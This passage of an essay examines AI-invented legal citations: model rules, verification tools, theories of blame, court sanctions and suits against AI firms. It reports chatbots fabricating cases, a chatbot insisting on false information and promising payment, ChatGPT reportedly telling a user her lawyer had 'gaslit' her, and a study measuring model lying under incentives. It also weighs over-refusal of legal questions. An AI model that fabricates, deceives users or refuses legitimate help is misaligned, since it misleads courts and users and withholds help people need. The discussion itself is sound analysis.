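OpenAI has since updated the Model Spec, including on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the October version around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty covers what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Another value, care, includes following professional norms and doing work that people can rely on. Presenting an unchecked citation as a checked one would violate both values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to an earlier one in philosophy and practice.

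Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. This difference probably matters less for false citations than it might seem. A model may invent a case because it cannot distinguish accurate recall from a plausible guess, and neither a rule against deception nor an honest character supplies the missing page number. Both can make the model more likely to disclose that it lacks the information.

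Models also do not always follow their developers' rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements of intended behavior and found inconsistencies. In March, Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) presented OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow the Spec. Written rules and training may make invented citations rarer, but software that prints citations only from a database works even when the model breaks the rules.

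### Costs and drawbacks

Looking up a case and comparing a quotation cost very little. Checking whether the case supports the claim can be expensive if an agent does it. GPT-5 needed an average of 15 steps for a short excerpt in Liu and colleagues' test. A decision model is much cheaper. In Demir's test, pplx-decider cost about one cent per 1,000 questions, and using it to check Gemini's answers raised the total cost by about 1%. Those questions were short, though, and a checker that reads whole opinions would cost more.

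Many law firms cannot send client documents to an outside company, which rules out most of the best models. To get around this, Demir trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on Jev's probabilities for 10,000 questions. Training took about 90 minutes on a single graphics processor. The small model did almost exactly as well as Jev, so a firm could run a similar check on its own machines. However, the small model also picked up Jev's mistakes.

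The time people spend on reviews is a larger drawback. When Demir set *k* at 10, the best method for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less. Lawyers who bought the assistant to avoid reading cases will feel that this review is extra work, but much of it is not, because courts already expect lawyers to read every case they cite.

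A more serious objection is that a cautious assistant may be less useful. Limiting the model to fetched documents wastes some of what it learned in training, which can be a lot. In Demir's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash saw only a case's citation and five possible holdings, and it chose the right holding 74% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Developers can keep most of this benefit by letting the model suggest searches from memory. If the database has a suggested case, the assistant fetches it and may cite it; otherwise the suggestion stays in the draft as an unconfirmed lead.

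Too much caution does the most harm to people without lawyers. Taranukhin and Shwartz cite a 2022 study which found that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems. An assistant that refuses every legal question would never give these people a false citation, but it would also withhold information it could support. People without lawyers also need different labels than lawyers do. They may read "Case found" as permission to file, so a public tool should explain in plain words that the case is real but that nobody has confirmed it helps their argument.

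Gaps in the databases will produce false warnings. About one citation in ten from ordinary appeal briefs was missing from CourtListener, so a free assistant that relied on it alone would mark about two real cases as "No source found" in a typical 20-citation brief. Users who see many false warnings may start dismissing them without checking. The assistant could let users upload a missing opinion, but it should label the copy as user-supplied, because a chatbot may have written it, as happened in *Mata*.

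Users may also stop checking because the assistant seems to do it for them. Steven Howe, the lawyer in *Farris*, filed false quotations drafted by a product from the company that runs Westlaw. Users would trust an assistant even more if it eliminated invented cases, and they might then miss real cases that the brief misrepresents. That is a good reason not to put an overall score or a "verified" badge on the finished brief. The assistant could instead show the cited passage beside each claim, so that reading it takes less effort than opening a database. Users would still skip some passages, but the assistant would have no passage to show for an invented case.

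## Careless and deliberate fabrication: how blame differs

Suppose two lawyers cite the same nonexistent case. One made it up to fill a gap in the argument, and the other copied it from a chatbot and believed it was real. Either way, the judge may apply a rule that no court has made, and the opponent has to pay for a search that finds nothing.

Both lawyers also falsely certify, by signing a federal filing, that they made a reasonable inquiry. The careless lawyer usually knows this is false, because a person can sincerely believe that a case they never opened exists, but can hardly believe that they read it. Careless fabrication therefore often includes a knowing falsehood about the lawyer's own work. Steven Schwartz is a partial exception, because he thought ChatGPT was a search engine and may have believed that asking it was research.

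Most people would still blame a lawyer who invents a citation more than one who carelessly files a false one. Philosophers disagree about why, and some of their arguments imply that the careless lawyer deserves no blame.

### Whether intent should matter

The argument for treating the two lawyers alike is short:

1. Courts respond to false citations because of the harm they do.
2. An invented case does the same harm whatever the filer believed about it.
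3. So the response should be the same.

The second premise is roughly true of a single brief, though someone who invents a case deliberately can choose what it decides and has a reason to make it hard to trace. Chatbots sometimes invent cases for points that real cases also support, as in *Johnson v. Dunn*. But copying a false citation from a chatbot takes less effort and nerve than inventing one, so it is probably much more common, and careless filers as a group may well have done more harm than deliberate ones.

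The first premise explains only some of what courts do. An order to pay for the opponent's wasted search compensates for harm, and the search costs the same whether the fabrication was careless or deliberate. A public reprimand also condemns the person, and harm alone can't justify that. A lawyer who makes up a case name to deceive the judge, and happens to name a real case that supports the point, has misled nobody about the law but has been just as dishonest as if the case didn't exist.

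The opposing argument starts from the person:

1. Blame depends on what people knew and how much they cared about those they affected.
2. The inventor knew the case was false and meant the judge to believe in it, while the careless lawyer did not know.
3. So the inventor deserves more blame.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse, unless his ignorance was his own fault. The careless lawyer's ignorance looks like their own fault, since checking the case would have ended it. But philosophers disagree about what makes ignorance a person's own fault.

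### Zimmerman and Rosen on ignorance as an excuse

Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that ignorance excuses people far more often than most of us assume. Applied to a lawyer who files an invented case without knowing it, their argument goes like this:

1. The lawyer is to blame for the filing only if they are to blame for not knowing that the case was invented.
2. Nobody can choose at will what to believe, so the lawyer is to blame for not knowing only because of something they did or failed to do earlier, such as skipping the check.
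3. The lawyer is to blame for skipping the check only if they knew at the time that it was wrong.
4. If they did not know that, they are to blame only if this further ignorance was also their fault, and so on into the past.

The chain ends only if the lawyer at some point did something while believing that, all things considered, they should not. Philosophy News quotes Zimmerman's conclusion that all blame is rooted in "witting wrongdoing". A lawyer in a hurry is more likely to think the draft looks fine, and seldom files one while thinking they should not. Zimmerman also requires the belief to be in the person's mind when they act, so a lawyer who knows the duty to check but doesn't think of it at the time has an excuse.

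*Culpability and Ignorance* (Rosen, 2003) applied the principle to ignorance of right and wrong as well as ignorance of facts. Rosen's earlier notes, *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999), describe an imaginary woman named Bonnie, whose values a virus has changed. She takes a taxi from a parent waiting in the rain with two children, knowing she has no right to it and not caring. Rosen suggested that she is ignorant too, because she doesn't know how much other people's interests matter. By his reasoning, she is not to blame for that ignorance, since the virus caused it, and so she is not to blame for taking the taxi. He called the reasoning "highly tendentious" but thought that ordinary selfish people might be in the same position.

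If so, a lawyer who invents a case could also escape blame by sincerely believing that winning matters more than honesty. Few people will accept that, which is a good reason to suspect that one of the premises is false.

### Hart and Sher on blaming the careless

In *Punishment and Responsibility*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended punishing some people who did not foresee the harm they caused. He asked whether the person had failed to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and whether this particular person could have taken them. If both are true, the person had a fair chance to avoid the harm and cannot be excused for not having thought of it.

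Greenberg's *What Does It Say About Me?* compares Hart's theory with Joseph Raz's. Raz held people responsible for what results when their powers of rational agency work or fail within their "domain of secure competence". Looking up a case is basic to a lawyer's competence, so lawyers who cite a case without looking it up fail at something they could easily have done.

George Sher's *Who Knew?* (2009) argues against what he calls the searchlight view, on which people are responsible only for what they are conscious of when they act. In one of his examples, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A dispute keeps her there for hours, she forgets the dog, and it is unconscious when she returns. She meant no harm, and it wasn't wrong to leave the dog for the few minutes she expected to be gone. Sher thinks most people would blame her anyway.

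The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Who Knew?* quotes Sher's full account of responsibility without awareness. The person must have had evidence that the act was wrong or foolish. Their failure to recognize this must have fallen below some applicable standard, and it must have come from their own attitudes, dispositions and traits. Sher needs the last condition to make the failure the person's own, because "you should have known" only points to a second rule that the person broke without noticing. A lawyer who skips checking citations out of a habit of trusting polished prose would satisfy all of these conditions.

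The criminal law theorist Kimberly Ferzan, who reviewed the book for Jotwell, still opposes punishing negligence. She argues that people do not directly control what they notice or remember, and that overlooking a risk reveals no moral defect because everyone does it all the time. Those who want to punish negligence usually want to spare people who are merely clumsy, but she thinks they cannot fairly distinguish clumsy people from the "culpably indifferent".

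Ferzan's objections apply more strongly to Alessandra than to the lawyer, because a person can decide to open a case but can't decide to remember a dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates duties to be aware of something from duties to inquire. Checking citations is a duty to inquire, so a lawyer who read none of the 20 cases in a brief did not simply have a lapse of memory. Lawyers also accept this duty when they enter the profession, so that judges can rely on it whether or not a lawyer is thinking about it at the time. For professionals, then, the weakest step in Zimmerman and Rosen's argument is the third, which excuses anyone who didn't realize at the time that skipping the check was wrong.

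The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that "responsible" can mean several things. In another of Sher's examples, a ferry pilot daydreams and hits rocks marked on the chart. Whether he should keep his license is a different question from whether his friends should think less of him. Similarly, a licensing authority can find a careless lawyer unsafe to practice without finding the lawyer dishonest.

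Holly Smith (1983) described three traditional positions on how far ignorance excuses people who are to blame for it, as a careless lawyer may be for not knowing that a citation is false. On the Conservative position, the ignorance is no excuse for what they do because of it. On the Moderate position it is a partial excuse, and on the Liberal position it is a full one, although they remain to blame for the earlier failure that left them ignorant.

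One attraction of the Liberal position is that two lawyers who skip the same check are equally to blame, even if only one brief turns out to contain an invented case, because the difference between them is luck. In practice, a court will usually punish only the unlucky one. But the Liberal position also implies that the unlucky lawyer is not to blame for misleading the judge, which seems too generous when the check exists to prevent that. The Moderate position fits better because it lets a judge hold the lawyer to account for the false citation while condemning them less than someone who made it up.

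### Frankfurt on indifference to truth

Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* distinguishes bullshit from both honest speech and lying. A liar cares what the truth is and tries to hide it, while a bullshitter, in Frankfurt's technical sense, doesn't care whether the statement is true, though it may happen to be. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt as saying that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive people about "his enterprise". The New Republic's *On Bullshit* similarly argues that the bullshitter has to hide his own indifference, and so lies about it.

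This closely fits a lawyer who signs a draft without reading it. Peter LoDuca would have signed the first brief in *Mata* whether or not its cases were real, and by signing he indicated that he had made an inquiry. He misrepresented what he had done rather than what he believed about the law.

A careless lawyer who trusts an AI tool too much may still care a great deal whether the cases are real, if only because fake ones won't help the lawyer win. What the lawyer does after learning of a problem with a citation is better evidence of indifference than the original mistake. Someone who withdraws the citation at once was probably just careless, while someone who leaves it in the brief did not care much whether the case was real.

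*The Polite Liar* (2025) quotes Frankfurt as calling bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are". If he was right, a lawyer who does not care whether citations are real might be worse than one who invents them. That is hard to believe about a single brief, because the lawyer who invents citations sets out to mislead the judge. It is more plausible over a career, because that lawyer needs to lie only when real law is lacking, while the indifferent one may file false citations in every case.

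### Whether the model is indifferent, or lying

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied Frankfurt's idea of bullshit to ChatGPT. They distinguish "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They conclude that language models produce at least the soft kind, and that whether they produce the hard kind depends on whether a model can have intentions. Wyatt summarizes their argument in *Output first*.

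Wyatt also reports objections that Gunkel and Coghlan made in 2025. Models tuned for correctness seem to track the truth to some extent. A human bullshitter could care about the truth but doesn't, whereas people dispute whether a model could care about anything. And if an answer is bullshit because of the process that produced it, then a model's accurate and useful answers are bullshit too. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* similarly argues that the charge misunderstands both the technology and Frankfurt, whose project was moral.

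Wyatt prefers to judge the output. He defines an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry as bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. His example is a chatbot's list of five philosophy articles that do not exist, which is very close to a list of invented cases. The definition sensibly classes such lists as bullshit, but it can't help assign blame, because it could also cover a useless citation that an honest clerk mistyped.

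Others keep Frankfurt's focus on how speech comes about. *The Polite Liar* describes "bullshit without bullshitter", in which a process rewards convincing statements whether or not they are accurate. This description fits the scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticized, and it does not require the model to have a mind. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. That may be convenient for studying their behavior, but it is not enough to justify blaming them. People can reasonably blame a lawyer for indifference because the lawyer knows what a court is and could have cared.

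A common definition of lying requires the speaker to believe that a statement is false and to intend the listener to believe it. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) uses a testable definition, under which a model lies if it knows the true answer but gives a false one because of an incentive, such as an instruction to deceive or a goal that a false answer would serve. The researchers measured hallucination as the share of wrong answers to plain questions and lying as the share of wrong answers when the model had a reason to deceive. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model.

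By this definition a model can lie, but ChatGPT probably did not lie when it wrote *Varghese*. Schwartz had asked for real cases, so the program had no evident incentive to give him a false one, and nothing suggests it had a correct answer to withhold. If a person asks a model to invent a convincing case and then files it, the person is the one deceiving the court.

### Six lawyers

The table applies these views to six lawyers who file an invented case.

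| The lawyer | Zimmerman and Rosen | Hart and Sher | Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents the case by hand | To blame if they believed it was wrong | To blame | Liar |
| Files an unchecked AI draft in early 2023 | To blame only if they knew that skipping the check was wrong | To blame | Indifferent or merely mistaken |
| Does the same in 2026 | Same test, easier to meet | More to blame | More likely indifferent |
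| Asks the chatbot to confirm the case | Excused if they thought this was enough | To blame, but less | Not wholly indifferent |
| Suspects the truth and avoids looking | To blame if they knew that avoiding it was wrong | To blame | Close to a liar |
| Files carelessly, then lies when caught | To blame for the lie if they knew it was wrong | To blame for both | Liar about the check |

Lawyers who filed false citations in early 2023 have the best claim to an excuse, because few lawyers then knew that a chatbot could make up a case. Rosen distinguishes ordinary prudence from maximal prudence with the example of Ed, a walker who strays onto unmarked private land. Ed could have looked up the boundaries at a municipal office, but nobody expects that of a walker, so he isn't to blame. Ordinary prudence may not have required lawyers to find out that chatbots make up cases, but it had long required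 them to read the cases they cite. Their ignorance about chatbots therefore excuses their trust in the tool but not their failure to read the cases. Looking up a case is easy, and Rosen thinks that an expert trusted with a high-stakes decision may be at fault for not knowing even something very hard to discover.

By 2026 lawyers had received many warnings. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Clay Calvert (2026) recalls writing about the problem for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, in 2023, January 2024 and May 2025. In January 2026 the institute's technology scholars predicted that a lawyer would cite false AI output that year and that they would have to repeat the warning. Elrod's statement that ignorance is no longer an excuse relies on the same kind of publicity. Lawyers who would once have been negligent therefore now seem reckless, because they know of the risk and file anyway.

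Knowing about a risk in general is different from knowing that a particular case is fake, and philosophers disagree about how specific the knowledge must be for someone to be blamed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zimmerman holds that people must have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, while others think it is enough to have foreseen that someone might be harmed. The second view is more convincing for court filings because recklessness never requires certainty. A reckless driver, for example, doesn't know which pedestrian will step out. A small risk for each citation also adds up to a large one in a long brief, judging by the error rates in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

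A published warning doesn't show what a particular lawyer noticed. The lawyer may never have read one, or may sincerely believe the risk is tiny after using a tool for months without finding an error. A lawyer who signs a colleague's draft may not know that AI wrote any of it. These lawyers may still be negligent, and the warnings make their negligence worse by raising the standard a reasonable person would meet. But the warnings make a lawyer reckless only if they alerted that lawyer to the risk.

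A personal warning is much stronger evidence that a lawyer knew the risk. Calvert describes T. Michael Morgan, a Florida lawyer whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned in 2025 over eight nonexistent cases from his firm's own AI platform. In May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused to let Morgan appear in a case there, partly because he had not shown that he had learned from the episode. If Morgan filed another invented case from an AI system without checking it, he could hardly claim not to have known the risk.

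Asking the chatbot to confirm a case is harder to judge. A lawyer who asks cares whether the case is real, but may also have noticed a risk. In early 2023 a lawyer could honestly have thought this was a check. By 2026 it was little better than no check, since anyone who knows that chatbots invent cases should expect them to confirm invented ones. On William FitzPatrick's account of culpable ignorance, which the encyclopedia describes, people are to blame for ignorance that comes from vices such as laziness or overconfidence when they could reasonably have been expected to do better. The account fits this lawyer, who chose the quickest source of reassurance when a few clicks would have given a real answer.

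Avoiding the answer is called willful blindness. Many philosophers reject Zimmerman's requirement because, if only conscious beliefs counted, people could escape blame by refusing to think about what they were doing. In the encyclopedia's example, Susan's friends argue that she need not pay taxes. She consciously agrees because she wants to fit in, but underneath she still believes that she ought to pay. A lawyer who is told that a case can't be found and decides without looking that it must be unpublished may be deceiving themselves in the same way.

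Willful blindness is usually worse than recklessness, because a reckless lawyer might have welcomed an effortless check, while a willfully blind one avoids checking for fear of what it will show. The stronger the lawyer's suspicion, the closer willful blindness comes to lying. A lawyer who is nearly certain that a case is fake is hardly better than a liar, but one with only a faint doubt is much closer to an ordinary careless filer.

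A lawyer who lies when caught filing false citations commits a second wrong, but the lie doesn't make the original filing deliberate. The lie may suggest that the lawyer never cared whether the citations were true, though people also lie out of panic or shame. If panic is the better explanation, the lawyer is fully to blame for the lie but was only negligent in filing the brief.

### People without lawyers

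An unrepresented litigant who files a case invented by a chatbot is the hardest person to judge. If blame depends only on harm, this litigant is as much to blame as anyone else, because the opponent's bill is the same. Elrod cites *Ferris v. Amazon.com Services*, in which a federal court in Mississippi ordered a plaintiff without a lawyer to pay Amazon's costs of responding to fabricated citations. But a sum that Amazon would hardly notice could be several months' rent for the plaintiff.

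The arguments about blame mostly favor the litigant. Rosen's higher standard for experts doesn't apply. The answer to Hart's second question, whether this person could have taken the precaution, depends on the error. Many litigants could find out whether a case exists if someone told them how, but far fewer could judge what a real case decided. Misrepresenting a real case is therefore easier to excuse than citing an invented one.

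Sher's view is less lenient. His examples include Scout, who gives a crying baby fruit juice with vodka because she doesn't know that alcohol is bad for babies. He thinks people blame her, although, as Jotwell explains, he accepts that a person "should have known" something only if they could have known it. Like Scout, the litigant never knew the relevant fact. But almost every adult knows that babies shouldn't drink vodka, while far fewer know that a chatbot can make up a court decision.

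A closer comparison is Rosen's example of Ed, a walker who doesn't know that someone has put a map of the property lines in his backpack. Ed could find out where he is by opening the pack, but he has no reason to look, so he is still blameless. A free service such as CourtListener's is like that map for a litigant who has never heard of it and has no reason to doubt the chatbot.

This excuse no longer applies once a judge or an opponent explains that the chatbot invents cases. The litigant may still be unable to check a citation properly, but can almost always leave it out. A litigant who keeps filing unchecked cases after that is reckless, but less to blame than a lawyer who does the same, because the litigant may believe that a filing without cases will fail and have nobody to tell them otherwise.

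## Dividing responsibility among lawyers, firms, vendors and AI developers

Several people and companies can stop a false citation before it reaches a court. A developer trains the model, a vendor may build a legal research product on it, a law firm supervises the people who use the product, and one or more lawyers sign the filing. Courts have put almost all the responsibility on the people who sign.

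### Why the signer answers

A patent case in Kansas shows how strictly a court can apply this rule. In July 2025, five lawyers for Lexos Media, which was suing the retailer Overstock, signed two briefs containing errors from ChatGPT. One cited case did not exist, and the briefs misquoted or misrepresented ten real ones. One of the lawyers, Sandeep Seth, had used ChatGPT without the other four knowing. He had told it to act as a judge and write an order in his client's favor, with supporting cases. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Kansas held that all five had violated Rule 11, because they had all signed the briefs and none of them had checked the citations.

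The court called the duty to check "nondelegable", meaning that lawyers cannot pass it on to a colleague or a program. If lawyers could blame a chatbot, they would be safer the less they knew about how a draft was written. The rule is also clear, because a judge doesn't have to work out who typed what or which program made the mistake. And it puts the duty on someone who can always carry it out, since a signer can open the case or delete the citation. Two of the Lexos lawyers had not read the briefs, and the court pointed out that they did not have to sign them.

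Rule 11 gives little guidance on whether vendors and developers are also at fault. It allows a judge to sanction lawyers, law firms and parties, so a judge cannot use it to sanction a software company for supplying a bad product.

### Co-counsel and local counsel

All five Lexos lawyers broke the same rule, but the court set their penalties according to how much each was at fault. It fined Seth $5,000 and revoked his permission to appear in the case. Christopher Joe, the lead attorney, and Kenneth Kula, who was abroad on vacation, had not read the briefs and had to pay $3,000 each. The court also fined David Cooper, the local counsel, who read the briefs on the day they were due but did not check the citations. Michael Doell, the most junior lawyer, paid nothing. His superiors had told him to make small edits to Seth's brief and did not expect him to question the law in it.

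Other judges have divided sanctions differently. The Kansas opinion mentions a Wyoming case in which the drafter paid $3,000 and the others who had signed paid $1,000 each. In an Oklahoma case, the drafter paid $3,000, a lawyer of record who had not signed paid $2,000, and a lawyer who had signed without reviewing the filing paid $1,000.

Local counsel are in an awkward position when they sign other lawyers' work. In Kansas, out-of-state lawyers can file only through local counsel. In a case before the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the local lawyer had sworn to remain responsible for an out-of-state colleague's filings. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.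 The judge did not fine the local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

If receiving a brief hours before the deadline excuses local counsel, outside firms have no reason to send their drafts earlier, and local counsel have less reason to insist on it. It would be better to reduce local counsel's penalty and increase the penalty for whoever sent the brief late.

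### Law firms

In 1989 the Supreme Court held, in *Pavelic & LeFlore*, that Rule 11 let judges sanction only the individual signer, not the firm. A 1993 amendment reversed this, and Rule 11(c)(1) now makes a firm jointly responsible for violations by its partners, associates and employees "absent exceptional circumstances".

Model Rule 5.1 requires lawyers who manage a firm or supervise other lawyers to make reasonable efforts to see that those lawyers follow the professional rules. Rule 5.3 extends this duty to the supervision of paralegals and other nonlawyers. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 applies both rules to AI, advising managers to set clear policies and supervisors to make sure people are trained. A manager can therefore break Rule 5.1 by running a firm where nobody checks citations, but is not automatically responsible for every mistake someone else makes.

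It is less clear when a firm's precautions should protect it. In January 2026, Richard Rollo of Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief with fabricated quotations in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which has its own version of Rule 11. When the other side pointed them out, he filed a correction that only removed the quotation marks, leaving the false descriptions of the cases. He also complained that his opponents should have talked to him before telling the court. Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, replied that there is "nothing to negotiate" when a lawyer submits false citations, and ordered Rollo and the firm to explain why she should not sanction them. The firm had to describe its AI policies and show any exceptional circumstances.

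Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had been testing Perplexity Enterprise, which the firm had not approved for general use. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. Will accepted these safeguards as exceptional circumstances and did not penalize the firm, but Rollo had to pay $2,500 himself.

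Butler Snow, the firm in the Alabama case *Johnson v. Dunn*, also avoided a sanction, but on a different legal basis. According to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*, Judge Manasco found that the firm had "acted reasonably" in trying to prevent the misconduct. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that she was using the court's inherent power and found no evidence that Butler Snow had acted in bad faith, or with recklessness amounting to it. She needed evidence against the firm to sanction it, unlike in Delaware, where the firm had to show why it should not share the blame.

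A firm's precautions can also increase the penalty for its lawyers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025), Judge Manasco cited the firm's repeated warnings as a reason to impose more than a fine and a reprimand. This is fair to lawyers who ignored the warnings, but it also lets a firm shift blame to its staff by sending emails and running courses, even if no one checks the citations.

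In the Kansas case, Joe's firm, Buether Joe & Counselors, had banned its lawyers from using AI platforms, and he and Kula argued that this should protect them. The court replied that a ban without training, enforcement or verification was not enough, particularly when the firm worked with outside lawyers whom the ban didn't cover. It ordered Joe to set up procedures to ensure that the authorities in future filings were accurate.

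Whether a firm had a working system for checking each filing is a better test than whether it trained its staff. Many large firms now have an AI policy and a course, so if those count as exceptional circumstances, the exception will cover most of the firms that can afford them. Courts could instead reduce a firm's share of responsibility if it trained its staff well, and waive it only if the firm had a working checking system and the lawyer got around it. Firms would still have a reason to train people, but a stronger reason to check their work.

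### Obstacles to suing a vendor or developer

The lawyer or the opposing party might try to recover money from the company whose software generated the fake case, but both would face serious difficulties under US law.

A lawyer who used an AI product has usually accepted terms that warn its output may be wrong and limit what the company must pay. The opposing party never agreed to those terms, so they don't bind it, and it has no contract to sue under. Its remaining option is a negligence claim, but in the United States people generally cannot recover purely financial losses from a stranger who was merely careless. Courts worry about unlimited liability, since one wrong statement can cost any number of people money. A false citation typically leads to legal fees or a lost case rather than injury or property damage.

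One exception is negligent misrepresentation, which covers some people and companies that carelessly supply false information for others to use in business. But the person who lost money must have been justified in relying on the information. Lawyers will find that hard to show, because the law requires them to read every case they cite. The opposing party's claim is weaker still, because it didn't believe the citation and spent the money proving it false.

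A product liability claim would not require proof of carelessness, but whether a chatbot's answer counts as a product is uncertain. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who became critically ill from eating wild mushrooms sued the publisher of the guide they had used. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them because the ideas in a book are not a product, though it accepted that aeronautical charts can be. A chatbot is somewhat like a chart when it supplies case names and page numbers, but more like a book when it makes a legal argument. Even if courts treated the software as a product, the rule against recovering purely financial losses would usually still apply.

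The EU's new product liability directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and people harmed by a defect don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. It covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data that people use professionally. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for wasted legal fees alone. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims against AI companies easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

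Marketing can weaken some of a vendor's defenses. If a company promises "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", as LexisNexis did, a customer can more easily argue that it was reasonable to rely on those citations. The promise may also become part of the contract, which would let customers recover financial losses unless the terms exclude them. But LexisNexis's wording arguably promises only that the linked cases are real.

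Regulators can act against false advertising without tracing one customer's loss. DoNotPay advertised its product as "the world's first robot lawyer", and the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of never testing whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. Under a final order in early 2025, the company had to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. But a vendor's advertising does not excuse the lawyer. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit expected lawyers to know how even a trusted vendor's tool can go wrong.

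### Rulings on AI providers

Courts have begun to decide whether AI companies are responsible for hallucinations, although not yet in a case about a false citation. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* reviews four recent rulings from China, Germany and the United States and concludes that courts increasingly hold providers responsible for managing the risk. Providers must take care but don't have to guarantee accuracy, and they won at least two of the four cases.

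In one of the Chinese cases, a chatbot gave a student wrong information about a university campus, insisted it was right, and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The student sued for compensation. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise did not bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person. It treated the chatbot as a service, so the company would be liable only if it was at fault. The company had warned users about the chatbot's limits and had taken steps against hallucinations, and the student had not shown any actual harm.

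The American case began when ChatGPT falsely told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in a Georgia state court in May 2025. The court relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong, and found no negligence by OpenAI and no damage to Walters.

German courts can also order a company to stop repeating a falsehood. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued such an order, on a preliminary basis, against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had made a false claim about the funding of the campaign group Campact. These orders require no proof of fault or financial loss, but they don't reimburse anyone. An order against repeating one invented case also wouldn't keep a chatbot from inventing others.

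Unlike the Chinese student, an opponent who had paid lawyers to expose an invented case could prove a loss, but fault would be harder to establish. A company that only warned users may have been careful enough in 2023, but a court could reasonably expect more once automatic citation lookups became cheap and common.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The suit closest to this question is the one Nippon Life Insurance Company of America filed against OpenAI in Chicago in March 2026. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim with Nippon in January 2024, and the court had permanently dismissed her case. According to the complaint (Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, 2026), she asked her lawyer a year later to reopen the case, and he told her this was impossible.

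Nippon says Dela Torre then uploaded the lawyer's messages to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, according to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026). By Nippon's account, ChatGPT replied that he had, so she fired her lawyers and used the chatbot to draft a motion to reopen the case. Nippon also says that she went on to make more than 60 filings in two lawsuits, and that these included a fabricated citation. It wants $300,000 for its losses and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

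Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and practicing law without a license. To prove interference, Nippon must show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally caused her to break it. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT predicts words and cannot have that knowledge or intent. OpenAI also says Nippon should direct its complaint at people who misuse the chatbot, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026).

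Nippon replies that the maker of a tool is responsible for it, and that OpenAI showed its intent through the way it trained the model. It also cites an OpenAI report that described the AI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face as "hyperfocused" on a goal. Kalish thinks OpenAI contradicts itself by calling ChatGPT both a helpful legal tool and a mere predictor of words. But those descriptions are compatible, since a law book is also helpful and has no intentions. Nippon's argument about OpenAI itself is stronger, because a company can make bad decisions about a program that has no mind. However, the natural accusation over an invented case would be carelessness, which is not among the three claims in Nippon's complaint.

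The licensing claim also fits false citations poorly, because an unlicensed program would break the law even if its advice were accurate. Kalish quotes an 1841 Illinois decision in which the court explained that the licensing law protects people from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". That is a danger to the person who gets the advice, but Nippon, which is suing, is her opponent. A broad ruling for Nippon could also take legal help away from people who cannot afford a lawyer.

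As of October 9, 2026, the judge had not decided whether to dismiss the suit. Either way, the result will probably be more relevant to chatbots that encourage hopeless lawsuits than to who should pay when a filing cites an invented case.

### Three ways to divide a $10,000 bill

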